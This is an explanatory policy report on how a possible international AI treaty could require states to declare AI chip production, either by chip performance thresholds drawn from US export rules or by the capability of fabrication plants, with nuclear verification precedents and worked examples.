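# Declaring AI chip production by chip performance or by fab capability

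## What would states declare about AI chip production?

In arms control, a declaration is a formal report in which a state tells its treaty partners or an international body how many treaty-limited items it holds and where it keeps them. Inspectors can then check the report. Researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed extending the practice to AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Such a treaty could require states to report the AI chips their factories produce, or to report every factory able to produce them, whatever it makes now. This choice determines which factories a state must list and therefore what counts as an omission.

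No agreement requiring states to declare AI chip production is in force, so much of the thinking about such declarations draws on analogies with older treaties, especially nuclear ones. The literature consists of feasibility studies and draft texts, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

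### What a declaration does

Verification means establishing whether a party is complying with a treaty. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Caughley, 2016) divides it into monitoring what the party does, analysing evidence of a possible breach, and deciding whether a breach has occurred. All three steps work better if the party has first declared what it has.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014) defines a baseline declaration as an opening count of the items a treaty covers, against which the parties can compare later information. The simplest version in the report gives a state's total stocks of warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Without these figures, a state could dismantle a hundred old warheads in front of inspectors and build a hundred new ones elsewhere, and the other parties would have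 no declared total to check against.

A declaration must also list things that inspectors can check. Under the 1991 START treaty, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two sides exchanged lists of their weapons by number, type and place. The treaty also provided for twelve kinds of on-site inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), these were meant to confirm what each side had declared or what satellites had already seen. An inspector at a missile base could read the serial number on a mobile missile and look for it on that base's list. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, by contrast, limited deployed warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each side declared the number it wished to count, and the other could not confirm it. A declaration of "AI chips"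 would have the same problem unless the treaty defined the term.

If a treaty obliges states to declare all their chip plants, failing to declare one is also a violation, whatever the plant makes. Under a treaty that only limits the number of AI chips, inspectors who learned of an undisclosed plant would have to establish what it had been making, perhaps from records that the operator had had time to alter. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical agreement in which states would report the existence, locations, specifications and serial numbers of cutting-edge AI chips, and also the machines that make them. One of the main violations for inspectors to detect would be the possession of many such chips at undeclared locations.

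Declarations do not reveal hidden plants on their own. The older inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Baker finds that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The agency later investigated secret facilities in four states, in three of them mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. But a formal statement commits a state to a claim that a tip or a stray document can contradict. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspect material, Syria answered that it was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

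### Why count chips where companies make them

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from production onwards and also monitoring data centres, the buildings that house large computer systems. A treaty could instead skip the factories and count chips in data centres, which looks simpler because that is where the chips are used.

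Scher and Thiergart worry mainly about distributed training, in which developers spread the training of one AI model over many sites. A state could divide a training run that needs 100,000 H100s (Nvidia processors that researchers often use as a unit of AI computing capacity) among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A site of that size would not stand out, because the world already has around 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a national government could probably hide such clusters if it already had the chips.

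That last condition is the case for looking at production. The number of chips a state ought to have follows from a sum that any warehouse keeper would recognise:

*chips now = chips at the start + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed*

Suppose a state reports a million AI chips in its data centres, and inspectors count a million. The count would be the same if another 100,000 chips had gone straight from the factory to an undeclared building, so the match is reassuring only if inspectors also know how many chips the state made and bought. With production figures, they could tell that chips were missing, but not where they were.

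Imports and exports leave customs records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include customs data among the ways to track AI hardware, but they list making chips locally as a way to evade it. Foreign customs records cannot show how many chips a state with its own advanced chip industry produces. The same paper proposes inspecting chip plants to establish how many chips they make.

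START again offers a precedent. Before the treaty, the United States estimated Soviet missile production largely from satellites, which could not observe a plant continuously or easily distinguish vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from other traffic. The treaty let each side station permanent monitors at the other's assembly plants for mobile missiles. Monitors counted the missiles as they left, and the parties entered the serial numbers in a shared database. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could not resolve US uncertainty about how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty began, or US concern that some were hidden.

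AI chips would have the same problem of old stock. Millions of them already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. Finding them would take sellers' records, reports from owners and intelligence work. New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced ones in 2024, compared with tens of thousands of data centres of all kinds. Uncertainty about old chips should also matter less as newer and faster ones come to provide most of the world's computing capacity, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would take more than a year. But this works only if tracking starts at the factory and the register has no gaps, because any unrecorded production adds to the stock that inspectors must later find by other means.

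Another, simpler reason is that chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues regard computing hardware as easier than AI's other main ingredients, data and algorithms, to place under controls that others can verify. A state can copy an algorithm in seconds without leaving a trace, but to obtain another 100,000 processors it needs a factory or a supplier who has one.

### From design to data centre

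Speaking of "the factory" is a simplification, because an AI chip passes through several companies, often in several countries. No single company has all the facts that a declaration might require.

Nvidia designed the H100 but owns no plant to make chips. It sent the layout, the set of patterns for every layer of the chip, to the Taiwanese company TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. A fab is a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, and it runs one or more process nodes. These are generations of manufacturing technique with names such as 16/14 nm or 5 nm, which no longer correspond to any physical length on the chip. TSMC makes the H100 on a process from its 5 nm family. Machines take months to print the patterns, layer by layer, on a wafer 300 millimetres across. The finished wafer is cut into separate pieces called dies. The H100's die is unusually large, so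 only about 60 fit on a wafer, and some of those will have defects.

A bare die needs memory and packaging before it is a usable AI chip. Most AI processors for data centres need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main makers, and they produce it in their own fabs. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and several stacks of HBM in a single package, with very short, dense connections between them. TSMC does much of this packaging itself. The rest may go to an OSAT, an outside company that assembles, packages and tests chips for designers and foundries.

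Technicians test the dies while they are still on the wafer, to avoid wasting expensive memory on a faulty processor, and then test the finished packages. The results determine which packages the designer can sell and as which product, because a die with a few faulty blocks may still work in a slower model. Electronics manufacturers mount the working packages in servers, commonly eight H100s to a server, and ship them to a cloud company or another buyer.

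| Step | Who carries it out | Facts in that company's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designer | Layout, intended computing rate, the products that use each die |
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Process node, die area, number of wafers, customer |
| HBM | Memory maker | Number and type of stacks, customer |
| Advanced packaging | Foundry or OSAT | Number of packages, dies and memory stacks in each |
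| Testing | Foundry or OSAT, with the designer's test programme | Number of working chips, grade of each |
| Server assembly | Electronics manufacturer | Chips in each server, serial numbers, destination |
| Use | Buyer | Location of the servers, work they perform |

To declare its output of AI chips, a government would need to combine information from several of these rows. The foundry can count wafers, but the chip's computing rate has to come from the designer, and the number of working chips is known only after the final test. These companies may also answer to different governments. If a Taiwanese fab makes an American design and an OSAT in a third country tests it, the treaty would have to specify which state reports the chip and at what stage of production the silicon counts as a chip.

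### Two bases for the declaration

An *output-based declaration* reports the AI chips a state's plants produced that exceed some performance limit. Researchers tend to borrow the limit from the export rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued in October 2023. The criteria in those rules include a chip's total processing performance, which measures its peak computing rate, and its performance density, which relates that rate to the area of silicon. Scher and Thiergart adopt the US criteria "for the sake of simplicity" and note that the US government had already had to revise its first version.

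The 2023 rules supply only the definition. They are US export controls that govern which chips companies may sell to China and certain other destinations without a licence, and they don't require any state to report what its fabs make. A treaty could adopt the American thresholds, set lower ones, or measure something else.

A *capability-based declaration* lists every plant able to make chips above the limit, whether or not it does so. The state reports where each plant is, which processes it runs and how many wafers it can handle. "Able" would have to be defined by the plant's equipment and processes, because its current products don't show everything it could make.

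A fab that makes only phone processors on a 5 nm process would have nothing to report in an output-based declaration, because phone processors are small, battery-powered chips that fall far below the American limits. A capability-based declaration would cover the whole plant, because TSMC has made both iPhone processors and the H100 on 5 nm-family processes. To switch from phone processors to chips like the H100, the fab would need a new design, new masks (the plates that carry the patterns for each layer) and time to raise the yield, but it could keep its building and most of its machines.

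The difference between the two reports is the fab's latent capacity, meaning the AI chip production it could reach by changing what it makes, without being rebuilt. To illustrate the scale with invented but plausible figures, suppose the fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and switches a tenth of them to a processor the size of the H100. If each wafer holds 60 dies and half of them work, those 5,000 wafers would yield 150,000 processors a month, from a fab that had declared no AI chip output. Whether they became usable AI chips would depend on supplies of HBM and packaging that the fab may not control. Latent capacity is therefore an estimate, and experts can disagree about it in good faith, whereas output is a count of chips already made.

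A capability-based declaration is also clearly flawed, because it omits the number of chips made, which is needed to calculate the inventory. Two fabs with the same equipment could give identical entries while one made a million AI processors a year and the other made none.

The two bases also differ on when an undeclared plant breaks the treaty. If inspectors found the phone-processor fab under an output-based treaty, the state would have had nothing to declare, and it would break the treaty only if it failed to declare AI chips that the fab later produced. Under a capability-based treaty, the state would already be in breach because it had not declared the fab when the fab became able to make AI chips.

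## How do the 2023 US rules measure a chip, and what falls below the line?

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, sets a performance limit for chips. Under an output-based treaty that used this limit, the phone-processor fab would have nothing to declare. One of the rule's two measures, performance density, depends partly on how the chip was made, so even a treaty based only on output would require some information about the fab.

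### Total processing performance

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. The rule calls one such step a multiply-accumulate and writes it as D = A × B + C. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how many of these steps a chip could perform in a second, and gives more weight to steps with longer numbers:

*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

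MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them.

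A chip with 100,000 multiply-accumulate units, each completing 1.5 billion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, would complete 150 trillion steps a second in total. Its TPP would be 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800, which is exactly the rule's main limit. A chip that completes 300 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers also scores 4,800. Hardware can often process twice as many numbers when they are half as long, and weighting by bit length keeps the score the same. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

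Many chips work at several bit lengths, and the rule uses whichever gives the highest TPP. Some chips can also skip part of the work when a table of numbers contains many zeros, and a manufacturer may advertise the higher rate that results. The rule counts only the "dense" rate, with no skipping. If a chip is advertised at 600 trillion operations a second with skipping and 300 trillion without it, the rule uses the 300 trillion figure.

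These instructions are so detailed because companies told BIS that the measure in the first version of the rule, from October 2022, could be calculated in several ways. That measure multiplied bits by operations per second. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling, but two governments that calculate differently would be in a treaty dispute before any inspector had visited a fab. A treaty would therefore need instructions at least as precise.

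TPP is a theoretical maximum, and the rule assumes that it equals the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its product literature. This works well for chips on public sale, because their makers want buyers to know how fast the chips are. But a state that makes processors for its own laboratories may publish nothing. Inspectors would then have to derive the rate from the number of multiply-accumulate units and the clock speed, details that designers guard.

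### Performance density and the transistor test inside it

The rule defines performance density as follows:

*performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres*

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and 600 square millimetres of applicable die area therefore has a density of 8. Only logic dies count towards the applicable area, so the stacks of HBM beside the processor add nothing. A logic die counts only if the fab made it on a process with non-planar transistors, in which the channel that carries the current rises above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat as in older planar transistors. Chipmakers have used non-planar transistors in logic processes from about 16/14 nm onward.

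The exclusion matters when a package combines dies from different processes. Suppose a designer packages a 5 nm processor die, with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres, with 700 square millimetres of cheap planar silicon. The planar dies don't count, so adding them leaves the density at 8 instead of lowering it to 2.4. If every logic die in a package is planar, the applicable area is zero, so the density is undefined and only the limit on TPP alone applies.

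Calculating a chip's density therefore requires knowing which process the fab used for each die, as well as the chip's speed and size. To learn the process, an inspector holding a finished package would have to trust the paperwork, cut the package open and examine the transistors, or go to the fab. It would make little sense for an output-based treaty to adopt this measure and ignore the fab's process.

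### Where the limits fall

The US control list labels the entry for these chips 3A090. In the 2023 version a chip falls under it by meeting any one row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

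Paragraph .a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and exporters need a licence to send them to China and certain other destinations. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips that, in BIS's judgement, a developer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters could ship these to China under an exception if they first notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

The entry does not apply to chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. If their TPP is 4,800 or more, they fall under 3A090.a but can use the notification procedure. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example of chips excluded from the entry.

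The next table applies the limits to the H100 and to seven invented chips.

| Chip | TPP | Applicable area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | below 1,180 | above 13 | 3A090.a, on TPP alone |
| Small data-centre chip | 1,800 | 200 | 9.0 | 3A090.a, on density |
| The same speed on more silicon | 1,800 | 450 | 4.0 | 3A090.b |
| Large data-centre chip | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 3A090.b |
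| Large, slower data-centre chip | 2,300 | 800 | 2.9 | Not covered |
| Very small data-centre chip | 1,500 | 150 | 10.0 | Not covered |
| Gaming chip | 4,000 | 500 | 8.0 | Not covered, because of its market |
| Faster gaming chip | 5,000 | 600 | 8.3 | 3A090.a, with notification |

The H100's area in the table is an upper bound. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so if some 60 of these dies fit on it, each can be no larger than about 1,180. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 falls outside the entry only if its density is below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. The H100's die is too small for that, so a designer would have to reduce its TPP to below 2,400, a loss of about 85 per cent, to get it out of the entry altogether.

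### Why density replaced link speed

Instead of a density test, the 2022 version of the rule had a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results, so a fast link is a fair sign that a chip is meant for this work. But a designer can slow the link without changing the arithmetic units. If the rule applies only to chips that exceed limits on both computing rate and link speed, a chip with a slowed link is exempt even at its full computing rate.

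In 2023, BIS reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. The revised rule replaced link speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

The density threshold also addresses another workaround, in which a buyer orders many small chips instead of a few large ones. A processor with a TPP of 6,400 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 8. If the designer divides it into four separate chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 on 200 square millimetres, so the density is still 8. All four meet the criteria of 3A090.a, although each has only a third of the TPP that would be enough without the density test.

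BIS overstated the effect of the density test when it wrote that the test "prevents the workaround". If the designer divides the same processor into five, each piece has a TPP of 1,280, and the entry doesn't cover data-centre chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density. Ten chips just under 1,600 have about the same combined TPP as an H100.

Older US limits on whole computers have a similar weakness. The 2023 rule keeps one, set at 70 "weighted teraflops" of "adjusted peak performance". To stop buyers from building a forbidden computer out of permitted parts, the same entry covers electronic assemblies specially designed to combine processors beyond the limit. It also covers special equipment for linking computers at more than 2 gigabytes a second, but not network access controllers, which ordinarily connect computers to a network. A buyer could therefore order many machines below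 the limit and network them. A limit on individual chips avoids the question of where one computer ends and the next begins, but the same question arises for chips when designers divide one into parts.

### AI chips that a declaration would miss

Exporters don't need a licence under this entry for chips below the limit. If a production declaration used the same limit, the treaty's accounts would leave out those chips, and the uncounted total would grow as more were made.

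Suppose a state makes a million of the very small data-centre chips in the table, each with a TPP of 1,500. Their combined TPP is 1.5 billion, equal to about 95,000 H100s, but the state declares no AI chips. About 400 dies of 150 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so a million of them need some 2,500 wafers before allowing for defects. That is a day or two of output for the fab imagined earlier, which makes 50,000 wafers a month.

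The comparison makes the small chips look better than they are. Ten of them need ten packages, more memory stacks and many more connections than one H100, and in training they would spend more time waiting for data from each other. TPP doesn't account for these drawbacks. Still, a state that wanted to build up computing capacity outside a treaty might accept them, since it could legally make each chip without reporting it.

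Chips for inference, the running of a finished model, fall below the line for a different reason: their speed can be limited by how fast they read memory rather than how fast they compute. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a conventional language model must read nearly all its parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3,500 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 50 times a second, and so produces about 50 tokens a second for a single user. This takes about 7 trillion operations a second. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 can perform about 187 trillion at 8 bits, so it would use less than 4 per cent of its computing rate, and multiplying its TPP by ten would not make it faster.

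Operators can reduce this dependence on memory by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all the users. Computing rate then matters more. But a designer could still keep an inference chip below the limit by giving up much of its TPP, and the chip would lose little of its usefulness as long as its memory was fast and large enough. Negotiators might accept this if the treaty's purpose were to limit training, but TPP would be a poor guide if they also cared about how many AI systems a state could run at once.

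### Chips that it would count needlessly

Lowering the limit would catch more of these chips, but also many others. The US control list has a far lower entry, 3A991.p, which covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more. At 8 bits that is a TPP of 64, one seventy-fifth of the main limit. In the 2023 rule, BIS made chips in this entry eligible for an exception for consumer communication devices. A declaration with a floor that low would include large numbers of chips for ordinary electronics.

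Gaming chips are a problem even at the existing limits. They draw pictures by doing large amounts of parallel arithmetic, which AI models also need, and TPP measures the arithmetic regardless of its purpose. The exclusion for chips outside data centres is meant to keep the entry from covering more and more gaming chips as they get faster. The agency was evidently not satisfied with this exclusion, since it asked the public for technical parameters that would separate the harmless chips more precisely.

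The exclusion for chips not designed or marketed for data centres depends on the designer's plans and sales material. An export agency can ask a company within its jurisdiction about these. Treaty inspectors would have to ask a foreign government, which might own the designer and have every reason to call a chip a gaming product. A buyer can also install a gaming chip in a data centre after the sale. A treaty without the exclusion would count all gaming chips above the limits, which would lengthen the declaration but reduce arguments about intent.

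Weighting by bit length also brings in some scientific processors. A chip that performs 75 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers reaches 4,800 (75 × 64). Simulations of weather or nuclear physics may need that precision, but AI training usually doesn't. If the chip is no faster on shorter numbers, it would be a slow AI processor for its score.

Counting too many chips is less harmful than counting too few. A state that declares a gaming chip can explain what it is, but if a chip is never declared, the other parties have no explanation to examine. Overcounting does burden companies, which would have to disclose production figures for consumer goods that have little to do with the treaty.

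### Memory bandwidth in the January 2026 licensing rule

By 2026 the United States had begun to consider memory bandwidth as well as TPP and density in its decisions about chips. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would review them case by case from 15 January 2026, provided that the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

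DRAM is the type of working memory used in both HBM and the memory on graphics cards. The new measure is the total rate at which the processor can exchange data with its DRAM, inside or outside the package. At the ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second, a chip could read the 70-gigabyte model about 93 times a second. Memory that the processor reaches over its links to other devices may count towards interconnect bandwidth instead. The rule doesn't cap interconnect bandwidth, but the applicant has to report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the peak power consumption. Moving memory traffic from one category to the other would therefore show up in the application.

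Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China once it reaches 4,800. The separate figure of 21,000 is the level below which the agency may be willing to grant that licence. An H100-class chip lies between the two. A treaty that adopted "the US limit" without giving a number would leave it unclear which figure applied.

US limits also change. BIS (2025) amended paragraph 3A090.a again after the 2023 revision. An export agency can change a limit at any time because each decision concerns the next shipment, but the parties to a declaration have to keep a running total. If they raised the limit from 4,800 to 6,000, chips between the two figures would drop out of the declared stock even though they still existed. The parties would then have to keep the old category open or recalculate the opening balance.

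The licensing rule is more useful to treaty writers as a model for checking performance claims. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must have no financial stake in any party to the sale, and it may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. Treaty inspectors could sample finished packages in much the same way.

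A laboratory test can more easily show that a chip's declared performance is too low than that it is correct. If a chip declared at 4,000 TPP runs at 6,000 in the laboratory, the declaration is wrong. A result of 4,000 shows only that the chip can reach that rate, because the manufacturer might have disabled some units or lowered the clock speed in a way that its customer could reverse. The laboratory would need the chip's design to rule this out.

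The rule also has a condition unrelated to the chip's performance. The exporter must certify that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from American customers who need chips made with similar or more advanced processes. So even a policy about particular finished products depends partly on what else the fabs could have been making.

### From single chips to total capacity

In November 2026 BIS applied TPP to whole data centres. Its rule requires a licence for covered chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. National Law Review (2026) describes the rule as the first to extend these controls from physical shipments to remote computing. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026),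 TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is consistent with a TPP of about 16,000 per chip.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting capacity between buildings. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical training run uses 100,000 H100s at 20 sites. Each site's 5,000 chips would have an aggregate TPP of 79 million, more than six times the limit, and the linked sites together would have about 1.6 billion.

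Declaring production in total TPP would show differences in computing capacity that a count of chips misses. Two states might each report 100,000 AI chips, one with a TPP of 15,800 per chip and the other with 2,500. The first would have made 1.58 billion TPP of computing capacity and the second 250 million. If each state reported the quantity and TPP of every product, the other parties could compare the totals and keep the inventory in the same unit from year to year.

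The November rule requires a licence only for chips and computers that the control list already covers, so a data centre full of processors with a TPP of 1,500 each would not need one, however high their combined TPP. To include these chips, a treaty would have to add up the TPP of all data-centre chips above a much lower floor, which would mean more paperwork.

The same rule imposes new licence requirements on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned recipients if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product name, the TPP, the quantity and the date. A report that named the plant that made the chips instead of the recipient would serve as an entry in an output-based declaration.

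The supplier of a finished product has all these facts, but a foundry that has just finished a wafer may not know the chips' TPP. US export rules therefore presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless the foundry or OSAT can establish otherwise (BIS 2026).

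## What makes a fab capable of producing AI chips?

A foundry knows which process it used to make its chips, even if it doesn't know their TPP. A capability-based declaration would rely on facts like this about the plant. The treaty would still have to define which plants can make AI chips, because in a loose sense a great many can. Google's first AI processor, used in its data centres from 2015, was made on a 28 nm process that chipmakers now use mostly for cheaper products. It performed 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP was 736, less than a sixth of the main US limit.

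Negotiators could define capability by the process a fab runs, the machines it has, the advanced chips it has already made, or the number of wafers it can handle. American regulations already use a version of each, though for export licences and subsidies rather than declarations.

### Process node and transistor type

The most obvious definition is by process node, so that a state would list every fab that runs, say, a 16/14 nm process or anything newer. But node names are partly marketing. In 2021 Intel renamed one of its 10 nm processes "Intel 7". When BIS first used the term "technology node" in its October 2022 rules, a company objected that the term had no consistent technical meaning. BIS agreed, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tied the term to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap.

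The resulting US category is the "advanced-node integrated circuit". As BIS revised it in January 2025, a chip belongs to it by meeting any one of these criteria:

| Type of chip | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm node or below |
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, whatever the node |
| NAND flash (storage memory) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | Memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres |
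| DRAM | More than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre |
| DRAM | More than 3,000 through-silicon vias in a die |

HBM makers link the dies in a stack with through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through a die. The last criterion can therefore cover a plant that makes dies for HBM even if its memory cells are too large to meet the first.

To check the logic criteria, an inspector would read the fab's process documents and examine a slice of a finished wafer under an electron microscope, which shows whether the transistor channels are raised. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry", since the foundry doesn't have to rely on its customer for that information. The node test is still easier to dispute than the transistor test, which leaves little room for argument.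 Samsung and STMicroelectronics have developed a planar 18 nm process for microcontrollers, the small processors that run cars and machinery. The process falls just outside the US definition on both tests, and a government that wanted to keep a fab off the list would have reason to describe its process similarly.

BIS has already had to correct its DRAM criteria once. Its 2022 limit was a "half-pitch" of 18 nm, a measure of how closely the fab spaces the lines in the memory. In December 2024 BIS replaced this with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres and a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, figures derived from the industry roadmap. Six weeks later, BIS explained that the roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model and that the 18 nm memory companies actually made was less dense. It changed both limits, which brought in fabs that the December version had missed.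 A fab making cells of 0.0022 square micrometres at 0.25 gigabits per square millimetre would have met the January definition but not the December one, with the same equipment. Under a treaty that used the December limits, its government could fairly have claimed that it didn't have to declare the fab.

### Installed equipment

Inspectors could instead compare the machines on the fab floor with a list. The machines arrive before the fab makes its first chip, and their manufacturers know what they have shipped. According to BIS, exporters typically keep staff at the customer's plant to help run the equipment, so inspectors would have a second source on what the fab has installed.

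Listing the equipment that makes a fab capable of producing AI chips is harder, because older fabs use some of the same kinds of machine. BIS's 2022 list covered machines "capable of" filling tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten so that any remaining void was no wider than 3 nanometres. One company replied that fabs had used such tungsten equipment at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. Another entry, for machines that deposit thin layers of cobalt, also covered equipment widely used at 65 nm. BIS narrowed the first entry, dropped the second, and changed "capable of" to "designed for" in many others. The new wording avoids covering ordinary plants, but it depends on what the manufacturer intended, which is an odd basis for declaring what a plant can do.

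An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is good evidence on its own that a fab can produce AI chips. These machines, sold only by the Dutch company ASML, print the finest patterns, and a fab is unlikely to buy one to make simple chips, such as those in washing machines. The absence of these machines is much weaker evidence that a fab can't produce AI chips, because a fab can use older lithography machines repeatedly on the same layer to print features smaller than those machines were built for.

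If a fab has everything it needs for a 14 nm process except one type of etching machine, its government could say that the fab is not yet capable, and the other parties could answer that it is one delivery away. A treaty could avoid this argument by naming a few types of machine and requiring a declaration as soon as a fab has any of them, though more fabs would then have to be declared. The parties would also have to track the machines after installation. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese foundries might resell part or all of a production line to a military manufacturer, so a one-time inventory could soon be out of date.

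### Advanced chips the fab has already made

A definition based on past production avoids speculation about what a set of machines could do. Inspectors would look at production logs and sample wafers, or buy the plant's chips and take them apart. But this evidence can come late. In 2022 TechInsights, a company that analyses chips, reported that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made a bitcoin-mining processor on a 7 nm process. The chip had apparently been on sale for about a year by then.

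Section 744.23 of the US export regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, uses a test of this kind, applying the advanced-node definition to whole facilities. Under the February 2025 version, an exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a facility in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country if the exporter knows that the facility produces advanced-node chips and that the item will be used to develop or make chips there. The performance of the chips doesn't matter. A fab that made only phone processors on a 14 nm process would be covered, along with its supplies for any older chips it made in the same facility.

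Exporters often don't know what a fab makes. When they don't, BIS requires a licence, as it would for an advanced fab, for chip-making equipment, materials, software and technology on the electronics part of its control list. A treaty could copy this default by presuming that a fab can make AI chips until its government shows otherwise.

A treaty could be based on either chip performance or fab capability, and BIS's 2023 package already used both. BIS had controlled AI chips and the production of advanced-node chips in a single rule in October 2022, then split the controls into two rules a year later. The chip rule applies according to a processor's performance, including its performance density, while the companion rule depends on the kind of chip a plant makes, whatever the chip is for.

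Even so, section 744.23 is narrower than a full capability test, because it applies where advanced production "occurs". A fab that had installed the machines but so far made only 28 nm chips could fall outside it. BIS can cover such a plant by adding its owner to the Entity List, which names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it had listed certain companies to impair their "current or potential" development or production of advanced-node chips.

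Naming plants also addressed exporters' request for a public list of the fabs concerned. They told BIS that two companies could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions, and that a cautious seller would give up a legal sale. BIS preferred to name companies where it could, but warned that its list would never be complete. Under a treaty, the government hosting a fab would state whether the fab is covered, and other parties would at least have a statement to check.

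The operator of a plant near the threshold could still claim to have made only trial wafers. Research centres such as imec in Belgium process small numbers of wafers with the newest transistors but cannot make chips in volume. A treaty would have to set a minimum number of wafers a year, or require research lines to be listed with their size.

### Wafer capacity

A list of capable fabs doesn't show how much they could make. The best existing model for showing this is a condition on American subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides $39 billion to bring chip manufacturing to the United States. Companies that take the money must agree not to significantly expand their chip-making capacity in China and other "countries of concern" for ten years, and the government can demand the full amount back if they do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology rule *Preventing the Improper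 Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) defines the terms of these conditions, which people in the industry call the guardrails.

NIST measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per year, the number of blank wafers that could enter production, and a packaging plant's capacity in packages per year. A "material expansion" is an increase in capacity of more than 5 per cent from adding a cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand), a production line or other physical space.

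NIST first proposed measuring capacity in wafers per month and including capacity gained from new equipment. Companies objected that most fabs don't always run at their designed capacity, that output rises and falls with demand, and that routine machine replacement raises it slightly. NIST accepted much of this, so it moved to annual figures and wrote each existing plant's baseline into an agreement with its owner. It also tied the test to floor space, because cleanrooms don't fluctuate with the market and are "substantially easier to monitor". An inspector can measure a cleanroom in an afternoon, but would need a fab's machine list and maintenance record, and would have to trust its engineers to some extent, to establish how many wafers it could start in a year.

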